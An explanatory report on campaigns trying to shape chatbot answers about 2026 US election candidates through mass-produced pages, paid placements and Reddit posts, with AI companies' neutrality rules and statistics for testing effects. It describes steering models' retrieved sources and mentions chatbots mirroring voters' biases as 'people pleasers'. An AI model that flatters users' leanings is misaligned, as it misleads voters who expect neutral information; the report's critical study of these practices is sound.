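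Filling in these entries takes time but little money, but other people control them. Ballotpedia's staff decide how to present a race, although the site invites candidates to answer a questionnaire and publishes their answers. Wikipedia is stricter. It strongly discourages people from editing articles about themselves and asks them to propose changes on a discussion page instead. Its terms of use require anyone who edits for pay to disclose it. Wikipedia also doesn't normally give candidates an article just for running, so a first-time candidate for a state legislature may get no more than a line in a table. CampSight judged Lloyd's Wikipedia presence lackluster, but there may have been little he could properly do about it.

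### Reddit and YouTube

CampSight also recommended that Lloyd post threads on Reddit so that chatbots would start to use them. Haines told Reuters that when his team began monitoring AI answers about Run for Something's candidates in the summer of 2025, statements on Reddit turned up in the answers the next day. This is one seller's recollection of an earlier generation of models, and Haines now thinks that chatbots have become good at distinguishing credible information from the rest.

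Posting on Reddit is free, but a campaign has even less control over a thread than over a Wikipedia entry. Volunteer moderators run each forum and can delete promotional posts, other users can vote a post down until hardly anyone sees it, and anybody can reply. A campaign that starts a thread about its housing plan may give chatbots many comments on why the plan won't work. It could avoid some of this by having supporters post without mentioning their connection to the campaign. But a local reporter who found out could easily write a story about it, and chatbots would probably cite that story.

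YouTube is safer, because a campaign can run its own channel and write the titles and descriptions. Chatbots still cite clips of old television interviews, which campaigns used to think mattered only for a day. If the broadcaster permits it, an aide can post a clip and label it with the question the candidate answered. Bad interviews can be cited for just as long, and opponents can post clips of them too.

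### The Visigent plan

Chatbots base most answers about well-known candidates on news coverage, so a campaign's next step is to get more of it. A press secretary can pitch stories to the local outlets that chatbots cite most. Litman said in June that she wanted CampSight to show candidates which outlets to approach, but Run for Something was still working on that feature. Getting this coverage takes staff time, and an editor decides whether a story runs and what goes in it.

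A campaign can also pay for the space. This is the main difference between ordinary GEO work and Visigent's plan for Mike Minogue in Massachusetts. The Jerusalem Post's copy of the Reuters story describes a plan with four parts:

- Visigent would create hundreds of policy pages and citations across the websites that chatbots frequently cite, as well as issue pages designed for chatbots to pick up.
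- "When the campaign is ready", it would buy placements on well-established sites that chatbots already cite.
- It would produce content for YouTube and for Reddit, which the presentation calls "disproportionately weighted in retrieval".
- It would track how the major chatbots answer political questions and keep altering the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform.

No candidate has hundreds of policies, so many of these pages would have to answer narrow versions of the same questions, perhaps about rents in Worcester and then rents in Springfield. Businesses already publish on this scale. PYMNTS's *Brands Shell Out Big to Get Noticed by AI Agents* quotes the chief executive of Evertune, which ran Orchestra's study, describing brands that used to publish three or four articles a month and were now trying to produce 100 or 200. But Google's spam policies prohibit mass-producing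 pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, and placing outside material on an established site mainly to exploit that site's ranking. Visigent's pages wouldn't necessarily break these rules, since Google allows any number of useful, original pages. If Google decided that they did, though, it could remove them from its results, and chatbots that rely on those results would be less likely to find them.

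The presentation's claim about Reddit is also stronger than the public evidence supports. Reddit threads appeared often in answers about Tom Steyer but made up few of the links in States United's count. Neither result shows how much weight a chatbot gives to a thread it finds.

Visigent would have only limited control over the fourth part, revising until the answers match, because it could change only its own pages and the space it had bought. Governor Maura Healey's official website, the Boston newspapers and the chatbots themselves would also keep changing. Even an answer that reflects a candidate's platform may not favor the candidate. A chatbot could describe Minogue's tax plan exactly as his campaign would like and then tell a voter who cares most about school funding that Healey is the better fit.

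Visigent's political work costs far more than CampSight, particularly once a campaign buys media:

| Service | Reported price |
|---|---|
| CampSight, basic subscription | $9 to $250 a month |
| Visigent's software | $134 a month |
| Evertune's service for businesses | about $3,000 a month |
| Visigent's software plus editorial, design and development work for large clients | up to $9,000 a month |
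| Visigent's political consulting | from $5,000 a month |
| The same with paid media, placements or influencers | up to $50,000 a month |
| Visigent's success fee for a "category win" | up to $200,000 |

One month of Visigent's cheapest political consulting costs as much as 46 years of CampSight's cheapest plan, which a school board candidate could buy. Thomas Howell, Visigent's chief executive, expects political fees to rise as the 2028 presidential race gets going.

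The success fee is the hardest of these prices to interpret. The published accounts don't explain what a category is or how a candidate wins one. It could be an issue such as housing, similar to a product category in business. Reuters reported that strategists' fees are tied to AI recommendation share, which here counts mentions, favorable or not. That would be an odd basis for a bonus in a race for governor, because almost any answer comparing the two major-party candidates mentions both. Minogue's share could have been close to 100% before Visigent did anything. A careful client would insist on a stricter measure, such as how often chatbots' answers favor the candidate, and would want someone other than the consultant to choose the test questions.

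### Testing again

After changing its pages, the campaign repeats its questions to see whether the answers have improved. This step is easy to get wrong. When researchers at the Center for Campaign Innovation asked a chatbot the same question about a candidate twice, they gave both answers the same favorability rating only 66% of the time.

Suppose a campaign asks a chatbot a question on Monday, rewrites its housing page on Tuesday and asks again on Wednesday. Even if the new page has no effect, there is about a one in three chance that the second answer will get a different rating. Half of those differences would be improvements, so about one campaign in six would see a better answer by chance and credit its new page. To reduce this risk, a campaign can ask each question many times before and after the change. It can also track a few questions that the change shouldn't affect, since a shift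 in those answers too would suggest that the chatbot or the news had changed. CampSight's daily score makes frequent testing easier, but a candidate may mistake random daily changes for real ones.

### Publishing attacks

The methods campaigns use to make their own candidate look better can also spread criticism of an opponent. Gehrke reports that in one state, AI answers cited an opponent's campaign ad as a factual source about a candidate's economic policy.

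American Bridge 21st Century, a super PAC, has made the most systematic public effort of this kind. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. On January 27, 2026, the group opened Research Books, a public website with its research on 37 Republican candidates (American Bridge 21st Century, 2026). The pages cover important votes and suggested messages, and some include video from trackers, staff who follow opposing candidates with a camera.

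Super PACs have long had a legal reason to publish such research. POLITICO's *How a Democratic heavyweight is using AI in the midterms* (2026) explains that posting it openly lets friendly campaigns use it without the direct coordination that campaign finance law prohibits. Before the 2020 election, American Bridge posted 1,043 pages on Donald Trump for other Democratic groups to use. The group now has a second reason to post its research openly, because chatbots have become popular and crawlers can usually open public pages. Kelsie Taggart, a vice president at American Bridge, told NOTUS that the group expects chatbots to be one of the main ways voters inform themselves before the election.

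Only some parts of Research Books reach voters. The site has its own AI search tool, which answers only from American Bridge's database. It also offers a connection through MCP, a standard way to link a chatbot to an outside source of information. An operative who sets up this link can have Claude or ChatGPT draft a press release from the group's files. A voter who has never heard of American Bridge won't have set up the link, so her chatbot will use the research only if an ordinary web search finds the public pages.

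American Bridge doesn't appear to have published figures on how often that happens. Orchestra's study makes it plausible, since explainers from partisan sources were among the individual pages that chatbots used most. American Bridge has also kept adding material. WisPolitics carried its announcement of research on Republican candidates for attorney general in seven states, and chatbots may find few other sources on those races.

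American Bridge fully controls its pages, but it is also responsible for their mistakes. In its announcement of Research Books, the group promised "verified opposition research" but listed Senate candidate Michael Whatley, who was running in North Carolina, under South Carolina. A chatbot might repeat this mistake, though a human reader would probably notice it.

### Who is active in each party

Most of the organizations known to do this work are Democratic or sell mainly to Democrats:

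| Organization | Political position | Known work |
|---|---|---|
| Run for Something Action Fund | Progressive | Sells CampSight |
| Caucus AI | Founded by two Harris 2024 analytics chiefs | Tracks answers and sources in federal and governors' races |
| GPS Impact | Democratic | Audits campaign websites and AI answers |
| Orchestra | Aligned with Democrats | Commissioned Evertune's study |
| Dewey Square | Clients include labor unions and government agencies | Audits websites for access by AI crawlers |
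| American Bridge 21st Century | Democratic | Publishes opposition research |
| Center for Campaign Innovation | Conservative | Studied answers about House and Senate candidates |
| Visigent | Wrote a plan for a Republican; its clients are secret | Offers pages, placements and monitoring |
| Relentless Awareness | Has worked for candidates at every level, parties not reported | Describes "AI-influence training" as already in use |

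There is little evidence that Republican campaigns try to change chatbots' answers. Litman said in June that as far as she knew, no one on the right was doing anything like CampSight. NOTUS looked at the AI tools that right-leaning organizations offered and found none that both collected chatbots' answers and advised candidates on them. The Republican National Committee and the party's House campaign committee didn't respond when NOTUS asked whether they help campaigns with this. Joanna Rodriguez, a spokeswoman for the party's Senate campaign committee, said any campaign organization ignoring large language models was "at risk of falling behind", but didn't describe any work by the committee.

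Republicans already use AI widely for campaign work. *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, found that 64% of the Republicans used AI for work every day, compared with 49% of the Democrats. Its questions about valuable uses covered tasks such as drafting proposals and summarizing research, but not influencing chatbots' answers. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* describes Republican strategists who use AI to poll simulated voters, scan social media for trends and produce ads, but it doesn't mention GEO.

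This silence is weak evidence that Republicans aren't doing it. CampSight needs publicity because it sells cheap subscriptions to many small campaigns, while a consultant with six wealthy clients has good reason to be discreet. Some operatives told NOTUS they suspected that other groups were quietly trying to change chatbots' answers. The most ambitious known plan was written for a Republican, and it became public only because Reuters saw the documents.

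Some Republicans have instead complained about the answers in public. The office of Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican in a competitive seat, posted a letter urging four federal agencies to protect the midterms from the risks of AI. One complaint in the letter was that AI models consistently draw on opinion websites such as Reddit. Lawler is also one of the 15 House members American Bridge covered when it opened Research Books.

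Although Democrats lead in GEO, the Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using two of the leading chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios. Staff may use Gemini, but they would need someone outside the committee to find out what the other two tell voters about Democrats.

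## Will a chatbot tell a voter whom to choose?

A chatbot will usually decline to tell a voter whom to vote for if she simply asks. But if she explains what she cares about and asks which candidate fits, it will often help, and it may end up naming one. Campaigns that want chatbots to recommend their candidate therefore depend heavily on how voters phrase their questions.

### The companies' rules

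In its election policy, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will be "objective by default, with the user in control". The company updated the policy on October 20, two weeks before the election. It doesn't want the model to manipulate users, or to hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them. It also accepts no political ads and bans the use of its products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate. But the policy doesn't forbid ChatGPT to name the candidate who best matches a voter's views, and the words "by default" suggest that a voter can ask for a less detached answer.

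OpenAI's more general rules are in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. On October 29, five days before the election, the company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to the Spec, a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A chatbot would presumably break this rule if it picked a voter's senator without being asked, but not if it compared the candidates on her own criteria.

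In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Much the same rules therefore probably applied when voters asked ChatGPT about their ballots earlier in October.

The revised Spec has a new section on context, which explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. As a result, a voter who complained to ChatGPT about her landlord in March and asks about the governor's race in October might get an answer centered on rents, even though her question didn't mention them. She may find that helpful, but she may also assume everybody gets the same answer.

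Anthropic explains in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) how it tries to keep Claude neutral. The company wants Claude's answers about politics to help people "reach their own conclusions". It rewards answers that do this during training, and it adds explicit instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai. Before releasing a model, it tests the model with prompts that express views from across the political spectrum. A model that defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence gets a low score. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, both tested by April 2026, scored 95% and 96% respectively.

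Those scores measure whether Claude treats opposing views equally, not whether it recommends candidates. A chatbot that recommended the progressive candidate to progressives and the conservative one to conservatives could still score very well.

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes OpenAI's test of its own models, which combines ordinary questions with prompts in polarized, provocative language. OpenAI found the models close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. A voter who has just watched an attack ad may well ask an emotionally charged question, so the results for neutral prompts probably slightly understate the bias voters encounter.

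Google has restricted which election questions its products will answer. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that in December 2023 the company said it would "restrict the types of election-related queries" that its chatbot, then called Bard and now Gemini, and its experimental AI search would respond to. The lists of links that replaced many of Google's election summaries in February 2026 seem to reflect the same policy. Gemini still answers many election questions, including those about the parties and the Georgia Senate race in Evertune's July study.

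The companies have a commercial reason to be careful. As Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* points out, critics on the right already accuse them of building models biased against conservatives. A screenshot of a chatbot endorsing a Democrat would help those critics. Refusing all political questions would be safe but would annoy the many people who want help with a long ballot.

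### When chatbots decline and when they recommend

Testers disagree about whether chatbots recommend candidates. Evertune reported that the chatbots in its study would not endorse anyone. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, whose team has collected hundreds of thousands of test conversations, was surprised at how willing chatbots were to recommend candidates.

Two other accounts support Haines. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters* reports that chatbots, including Claude, gave advice on which candidates to watch after receiving only minimal information. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* describes a separate analysis, which concluded that ChatGPT and Gemini tended to favor certain parties when asked whom users should vote for. The chatbots in that analysis almost certainly did not always refuse to answer.

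The disagreement probably comes from the different questions they asked. Evertune asked mainly about issues and where parties and candidates stood on them, which reveals nothing about the asker's own views. CampSight asks its questions as invented voters with particular worries, so the chatbot can match candidates to those worries.

Real voters have found the same difference by accident. Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter who photographed her ballot, first asked Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?" It declined. According to the New York Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, she then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options, and Claude linked to voter guides and described each race in detail. In the open primary for mayor, she wanted above all to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who seemed likely to take one of the top two places. Claude advised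 her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced to the general election.

Claude did eventually tell Taylor whom to vote for, but she had supplied the goal, and Claude advised her on which vote would best serve it. It could do that without judging who would make the better mayor.

Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta who considers himself a libertarian, had a similar experience with ChatGPT. Before Georgia's primary in May, he asked it which candidate was the most libertarian. It resisted naming one until he told it to rely on the candidates' voting history, and then it suggested Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state, who was running for governor. Johnson told The New York Times he wasn't sure everything in the answer was correct.

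The criterion also mattered. Only people who have served in a legislature have a voting history, so it is a less neutral measure than it sounds. A first-time candidate could have published the most libertarian platform in Georgia and still had no votes to compare.

*People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (NPR, 2026) reports that ChatGPT drew this distinction with Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia. When he reminded it that it had once refused to discuss politics with him, it replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates "according to criteria you choose". He spent hours going over his ballot with it. He explained that he usually votes for Republicans, but chooses a Democrat or a third party when the Republican is part of the Make America Great Again movement.

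With a rule like that, a chatbot can largely settle a vote without recommending anyone, just by deciding whether the Republican belongs to the movement. That may look like a simple fact, but people who follow West Virginia politics might well disagree about it. Similarly, the ChatGPT answer that called Roy Cooper "a poor fit" for moderate Republicans endorsed nobody, but it amounted to advice against Cooper for any moderate Republican who read it.

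During the 2024 presidential election, MIT researchers had already used indirect questions to get predictions that chatbots wouldn't make outright. From July to November, they put 12,000 questions to a dozen large language models nearly every day and collected more than 16 million responses (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). The models seemed to have a safeguard against predicting the winner, so the researchers asked questions related to exit polls and worked out from the answers which candidate's voters each model treated as more representative of all voters.

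This makes it easy for a consultant to get either result. Tests that ask directly for an endorsement will find chatbots neutral, while tests that ask for the best candidate on housing will find plenty of recommendations.

### Tom Steyer in sixth place

Run for Something's case study of Tom Steyer is the clearest published example of chatbots ranking candidates. NOTUS's story about it, as reprinted by Stocktonia, quotes a passage describing "ranked lists" of candidates on affordability for the working class, with Steyer sixth. A voter who asks for such a list isn't asking for an endorsement or getting one, but she sees which candidate is first and may not read as far as the sixth.

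Sixth place was disappointing for a candidate who had spent so much of his own money, though not a disaster on a California primary ballot with 61 candidates for governor. Even if the case study recorded every answer correctly, it can't show that chatbots kept Steyer out of the general election. That would require knowing how many voters asked such questions, how many of them saw the low rankings, and how many of those would otherwise have voted for him. That last number would have to exceed his margin behind the second-place candidate. The published account of the study contains none of these numbers.

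A study would also have to compare voters who asked a chatbot with similar voters who didn't. People who ask a chatbot about the cost of living may differ from other voters in age, education or politics, and they may already have had doubts about a billionaire. Steyer's spending makes the chatbots' effect even harder to isolate, because it must have made him familiar to many Californians through other sources.

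Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in Corona, California, told The New York Times that he had felt overwhelmed by the choice for governor. He uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates were closest to his values. He narrowed the field to Steyer and Xavier Becerra, asked Claude how to vote strategically, and chose Becerra. He filled out the whole ballot in less than half an hour.

Siebelink's vote could count as one that Steyer lost after a chatbot's advice. But Siebelink had also narrowed 61 candidates to two with Claude's help, and Steyer was one of them. That doesn't fit well with the idea that chatbots were hiding Steyer from voters. Siebelink might have chosen Becerra anyway, or he might never have seriously considered Steyer without Claude.

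His final question, like Taylor's, was about strategy. The answer depends on polls and on who seems likely to advance, so a better page about affordability on Steyer's website would hardly have changed it.

### Different answers for different voters

In the 2024 MIT study, the researchers also added personal statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" to their questions. The answers tended to shift in response, more in some models than in others. The researchers concluded that models "can be sensitive to steering" and saw a conflict between being helpful to the particular user and staying neutral about the election.

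OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do both. A chatbot needs to consider a voter's stated priorities to help them choose among 61 candidates, but if it follows those priorities closely, it may describe the same politician as a pragmatist to one person and a sellout to another. Sarah Cen, the study's lead author, suggested to Kulp that a chatbot should start with a fairly generic answer and get more specific as the conversation continues.

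The study's models are long outdated, and its findings about the candidates are now mainly of historical interest. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, his scores dropped for almost every adjective except "incompetent". Harris's scores rose for some of the same adjectives, including "charismatic" and "compassionate", while Donald Trump's rose for "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers warned that the change of candidate didn't necessarily cause these shifts. A campaign's record of how chatbots described its candidate in July may be out of date by October.

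Chara Podimata of MIT, a co-author of the study, wanted researchers to repeat this kind of work at every US election. She is now studying voters' use of AI with the political scientists Adam Berinsky and Charles Stewart III. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the three thought it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy, and were still working out how to analyze their data with statistical rigor. But Berinsky was already confident that voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

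Chatbots' answers vary by chance, so a researcher who wants to know whether a voter's stated party makes a difference has to ask many times as a Democrat and many times as a Republican, then repeat this for other chatbots, races and wordings. The number of conversations grows quickly, so a study can reach 16 million.

Other researchers worry more about chatbots agreeing with users' politics than about chatbots' own politics. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, told The New York Times that AI tends to mirror users' biases and to describe candidates from the voter's point of view. Rafael Batista, a postdoctoral fellow at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that pushes people further the way they already lean, leaving them more confident without necessarily having learned much. Adam Johnson had also noticed this, calling ChatGPT "kind of a people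 pleaser".

If they are right, a campaign has less to gain from chatbots in an ordinary contest between a Democrat and a Republican than the consultants suggest. A chatbot will probably tell a loyal Republican who describes his views that the Republican suits him, whether or not the campaign has hired anyone. The choice is more open when party doesn't settle it. Taylor, Siebelink and Chris Johnson were all voting in primaries, where each had to choose among several candidates from roughly the same side. Rand himself used AI for a school board election.

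Rand uploaded an hourlong video of a candidate forum and asked the chatbot which candidates best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics more closely than he did agreed with his reasoning. Because Rand supplied the evidence himself instead of leaving the chatbot to find it on the web, a candidate could influence the answer mainly by speaking clearly at the forum.

Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, would ideally like election tools to use a curated, verified database, for similar reasons. The nonprofit VoteMate has built such an assistant, which answers questions about a voter's ballot with data from Democracy Works, Ballotpedia, Congress.gov and other nonpartisan sources. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes plans to test the assistant against other tools. Candidates could still influence its answers somewhat, for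 example by filling out Ballotpedia's questionnaire, but publishing hundreds of policy pages would probably have no effect.

But most voters use the general chatbots, and Velez expects those to favor candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, since their views are easier to find. Something like this happened when Adam Johnson asked ChatGPT about West Virginia's Senate race and told it that he was on the left on immigrants and refugees. ChatGPT could describe the Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito's record in some detail, including her support for stronger border enforcement and for the Trump administration's border policies. But it had found less detailed material on immigration from her Democratic opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and wrote that it had avoided assigning her "generic Democratic positions without evidence".

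That answer was careful and followed OpenAI's rules, but it gave a voter who might have agreed with Anderson on refugees little information about her views. A clear page on the subject could have helped ChatGPT compare her position with Capito's record without recommending Anderson.

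## Does this work change what chatbots say?

Experiments suggest that web pages do change chatbots' answers, though usually not by much. In the most direct test on election questions so far, rewriting one page in a party's favor typically raised the party's presence in the answers by zero to about four percentage points. Campaigns and consultants report much bigger changes, including a chatbot that switched its recommendation from one candidate to another. Some of these reports may well be right, particularly in small races that few people have written about, but they don't rule out chance or other likely causes of the changes.

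### What goes into a recommendation share

Visigent measures success by AI recommendation share, the percentage of collected chatbot answers that name a campaign's candidate, favorably or not. A candidate named in 8 of 20 answers has a share of 40%.

The tester decides which answers to collect, and those decisions can affect the result more than anything the campaign publishes. The most obvious decision is how to word the questions. "What is Mike Minogue's housing plan?" will almost always produce an answer with Minogue's name in it, while "Who would do most to bring down rents in Massachusetts?" may not. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a critical survey of 45 studies, describes a test of this difference on 112 startups, which are in much the same position as a first-time candidate. ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of their products by name but mentioned them in only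 3.3% of its answers to general questions.

How the invented voter is described matters even more. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) put questions from 36,300 invented voters to five models during Japan's lower house election in February 2026. When a voter stated a position on a policy issue, the models' recommendations moved by 50 to 98 percentage points. Demographic details such as gender moved them by 7 points at most. A consultant who gives the invented voters the candidate's opinions can therefore report a high share without changing any web pages.

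Test results can also depend heavily on which chatbots and language the tester chooses. *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) summarizes the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test of chatbot answers about voting. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, complete answers 89% of the time in English and 82% in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time in English and less than 40% in Spanish. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites a comparison of four live AI search engines that found extremely little overlap in the pages they cited for the same question. An average across chatbots can hide these differences. Ideally, a campaign would weight each chatbot by how many of the campaign's voters use it, but campaigns rarely know this.

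Researchers also often use the developer interface rather than the app, because it is faster and cheaper when they ask thousands of questions. This led to a dispute just before the election, which McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had found that about a third of Claude's answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web.

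Finally, the tester has to decide whether to count refusals in the total, as Miyazaki and Hall did. When the voter stated no policy position, GPT-5 Mini recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party in only 4.6% of its answers, mostly because it declined to recommend any party in 55.3%. Among the answers that did recommend a party, the LDP's share was about 10%. Either figure is defensible, but if a consultant uses the first method before the work and the second after it, the client's share will appear to double even if the chatbot's answers haven't changed.

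A similar problem affects counts of citations. In one study that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT didn't search the web in 57.8% of its runs. Martinez breaks down the chance of a citation into three parts:

chance of citation = chance of a search × chance that the search finds the page × chance that the chatbot cites a page it has found

Suppose the chatbot searches 42% of the time, finds the campaign's housing page in half of those searches, and cites the page 60% of the times it finds it. The page then appears in about 13% of all answers. A dashboard that counts only answers involving a search would show 30%, which overstates how often voters would see the page cited.

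### How many answers a campaign needs

Jordan Haines of Run for Something told WTOP that his team was struck by the "volatility and noise" in chatbots' answers, which can easily make a small sample misleading.

If the share is 40% from 20 answers, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), or about 21 percentage points. The true share, which the campaign would get if it could keep asking forever, could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 61%. If next week's 20 answers give a share of 55%, the campaign has learned almost nothing about whether its new pages worked.

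A campaign can calculate in advance how many answers it needs. For a rise from a share p₁ to a share p₂, the standard formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of answers to collect before the change, and again after it. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the campaign an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. Because the size of the rise is squared, small improvements are very expensive to detect:

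| Real change in share | Answers needed before, and again after |
|---|---|
| 40% to 70% | about 40 |
| 40% to 55% | about 170 |
| 40% to 45% | about 1,530 |
| 40% to 42% | about 9,500 |

If CampSight's first 300,000 test conversations had been divided evenly among Run for Something's roughly 400 endorsed candidates, each candidate would have had about 750, or 375 before a change and 375 after it. That is about enough to detect a rise of ten percentage points.

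The formula is also valid only if the answers are independent, and they usually aren't. Answers to the same question resemble each other more than answers to different questions do. Suppose a campaign asks 20 questions ten times each, and half of the variation in the answers comes from differences between the questions. The 200 answers then contain about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 16 points instead of 7. Asking the same questions before and after a change helps, since each question is compared with itself, but the result then applies only to those 20 questions.

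Repeating each question is still necessary. Researchers who followed four AI search engines for 45 days found that two answers to the same question shared only about 34% to 42% of their combined sources. The overlap was about as low between answers from the same day, so news didn't cause most of the variation. The researchers suggested asking each question seven or eight times as a starting point, though Martinez warns that this number comes from a small set of Swiss questions.

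### Do citations of a candidate's website make answers kinder?

The Center for Campaign Innovation's study, published on September 16, 2026, is the best evidence on this from the midterms. The center rated how favorable each of 3,816 chatbot answers was to the candidate, with about 24 answers per candidate across 80 races. EconoTimes reports that answers citing the candidate's own site weren't rated more favorable than the others.

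This finding weakens the case consultants make when they sell citations as if they were endorsements. The comparison covered thousands of answers, so a large average difference would probably have shown up, even though repeated questions got the same rating only 66% of the time. The study provides much weaker evidence about any one candidate, because 24 answers are too few.

Websites could still have an effect despite this result, because the center only observed which answers cited a candidate's site and didn't run an experiment. Chatbots may turn to a campaign's website mostly when they find little news coverage, and candidates with little coverage may get lukewarm answers anyway. If the site improved those answers somewhat, they could end up with the same ratings as answers about better-known candidates, hiding the improvement. Conversely, if chatbots cited campaign sites mainly in answers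 about issues, where scandals don't come up, those answers could look more favorable even if the sites had no effect. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to ask the same question about the same candidate with and without the site available to the chatbot.

Favorability is also only one thing a campaign might want. According to the study, an answer citing the candidate's site could still adopt the campaign's preferred framing. For example, an answer that calls a tax break for developers "a plan to build more homes" may be rated neutral but would please the campaign.

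The Democratic consultancy GPS Impact reports more encouraging results, but they are about citations. In Campaigns & Elections' *Five Ways Campaigns Can Win AI Search*, the firm says that in its tests, just adding content raised the share of citations to pages a candidate controls from the usual 15–20% to 30% or more. This is plausible, since a chatbot can't cite a page that doesn't exist. Gehrke also writes that the firm's audits of elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Tennessee found that simple steps could give campaigns more control over their message. But the audits compared campaigns that differed in many ways besides their websites, as did Evertune's comparison of Jon Ossoff and Mike Collins in Georgia.

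### Dustin Lloyd's changed recommendation

The New York Times reported that a chatbot began to favor Dustin Lloyd, the candidate for the Missouri legislature who used CampSight, after he changed his website. The chatbot had at first recommended his opponent in the Democratic primary, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses. Helping small businesses was also one of Lloyd's themes, but the chatbots had missed it.

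Part of this story is plausible. After Lloyd published his questions and answers, chatbots connected his personal history to his policy goals. When an answer contains a detail that appears on only one page, the chatbot very likely got it there. There is also very little information online about a legislative primary, so one new page can have a large effect on chatbots' answers.

The changed recommendation is weaker evidence, because a chatbot's choice will sometimes change by chance. If it had recommended Lloyd half the time all along, one test before the campaign's work and one after would have had a one in four chance of producing "Lakins, then Lloyd". If 40 campaigns each ran such a test, about ten would get the same favorable result by chance, and those ten would be the most likely to tell a reporter about it.

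The chatbot may also have changed. Companies update their models and search tools without telling campaigns, sometimes in the middle of a test. When States United asked Google's AI why lists of links had replaced its election summaries, the response cited efforts to improve accuracy, along with making AI search easier to monetize. Such an update could change the recommendations in hundreds of races on the same day, and campaigns that had just edited their websites could mistake the change for a result of their edits.

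A third possibility is that other new pages changed the answer. Lloyd told NOTUS, in the article Stocktonia reprinted, that he had also become more consistent on social media and that his reach there had "blown up". CampSight had suggested changes to the website's code as well as its wording. Local outlets may have written about the primary as it got closer, and Lakins may have changed or removed her own pages. Even if Lloyd's work as a whole changed the answer, it's hard to know which part did.

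A campaign can rule out most of these explanations by tracking similar races where nobody changed anything. Suppose a chatbot recommends Lloyd in 40% of answers before the new page and 65% after it. Over the same weeks, the rate for similar candidates in 20 other districts, who didn't change their websites, rises from 40% to 50%. The best estimate of the page's effect is 15 points, not 25, because something else raised all the candidates' rates by 10 points.

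In a website study that Martinez reviews, visits from ChatGPT to the site grew 5.7-fold after its owners optimized some of the pages. But visits to the pages they left alone grew 3.5-fold, because more people were using ChatGPT. After accounting for this growth, the researchers estimated that the optimization had multiplied visits by 1.82, though one of their checks suggested that even this increase could be due to chance.

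Unchanged races can't rule out local news or a mistake by Lakins as the explanation. To do that, a company with many clients, such as CampSight, could randomly choose half of the campaigns that want a new page to publish it this week, ask the other half to wait three weeks, and compare chatbots' answers about the two groups in the meantime. This would cost very little, and with dozens of campaigns it would provide better evidence than any number of success stories.

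### Experiments with rewritten pages

Researchers have run controlled experiments on GEO since Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues named it in November 2023. Their paper is now mainly of historical interest, but its claim that GEO increases visibility by up to 40% still appears in sales material.

Aggarwal's team assembled 10,000 questions and gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the top five Google results for each. They rewrote one of the five pages in nine different ways, for example by adding quotations, adding statistics or repeating keywords, and compared the answers with those based on the original page. Their main measure was the share of the answer that came from the page, with more weight on earlier sentences:

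visibility of a page = sum of |s| × e^(−pos(s)/n) over the sentences that cite the page, divided by the same sum over all sentences that cite any page

In this formula, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its place in the answer and n is the number of sentences. If an answer has four sentences of equal length and each cites a different page, the page cited in the first sentence gets about 35% of the visibility and the page cited in the last gets about 17%. Later researchers have kept the same basic measures. For example, *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports word count, position and the two combined. It separately checks whether the answers are still relevant and faithful to their sources.

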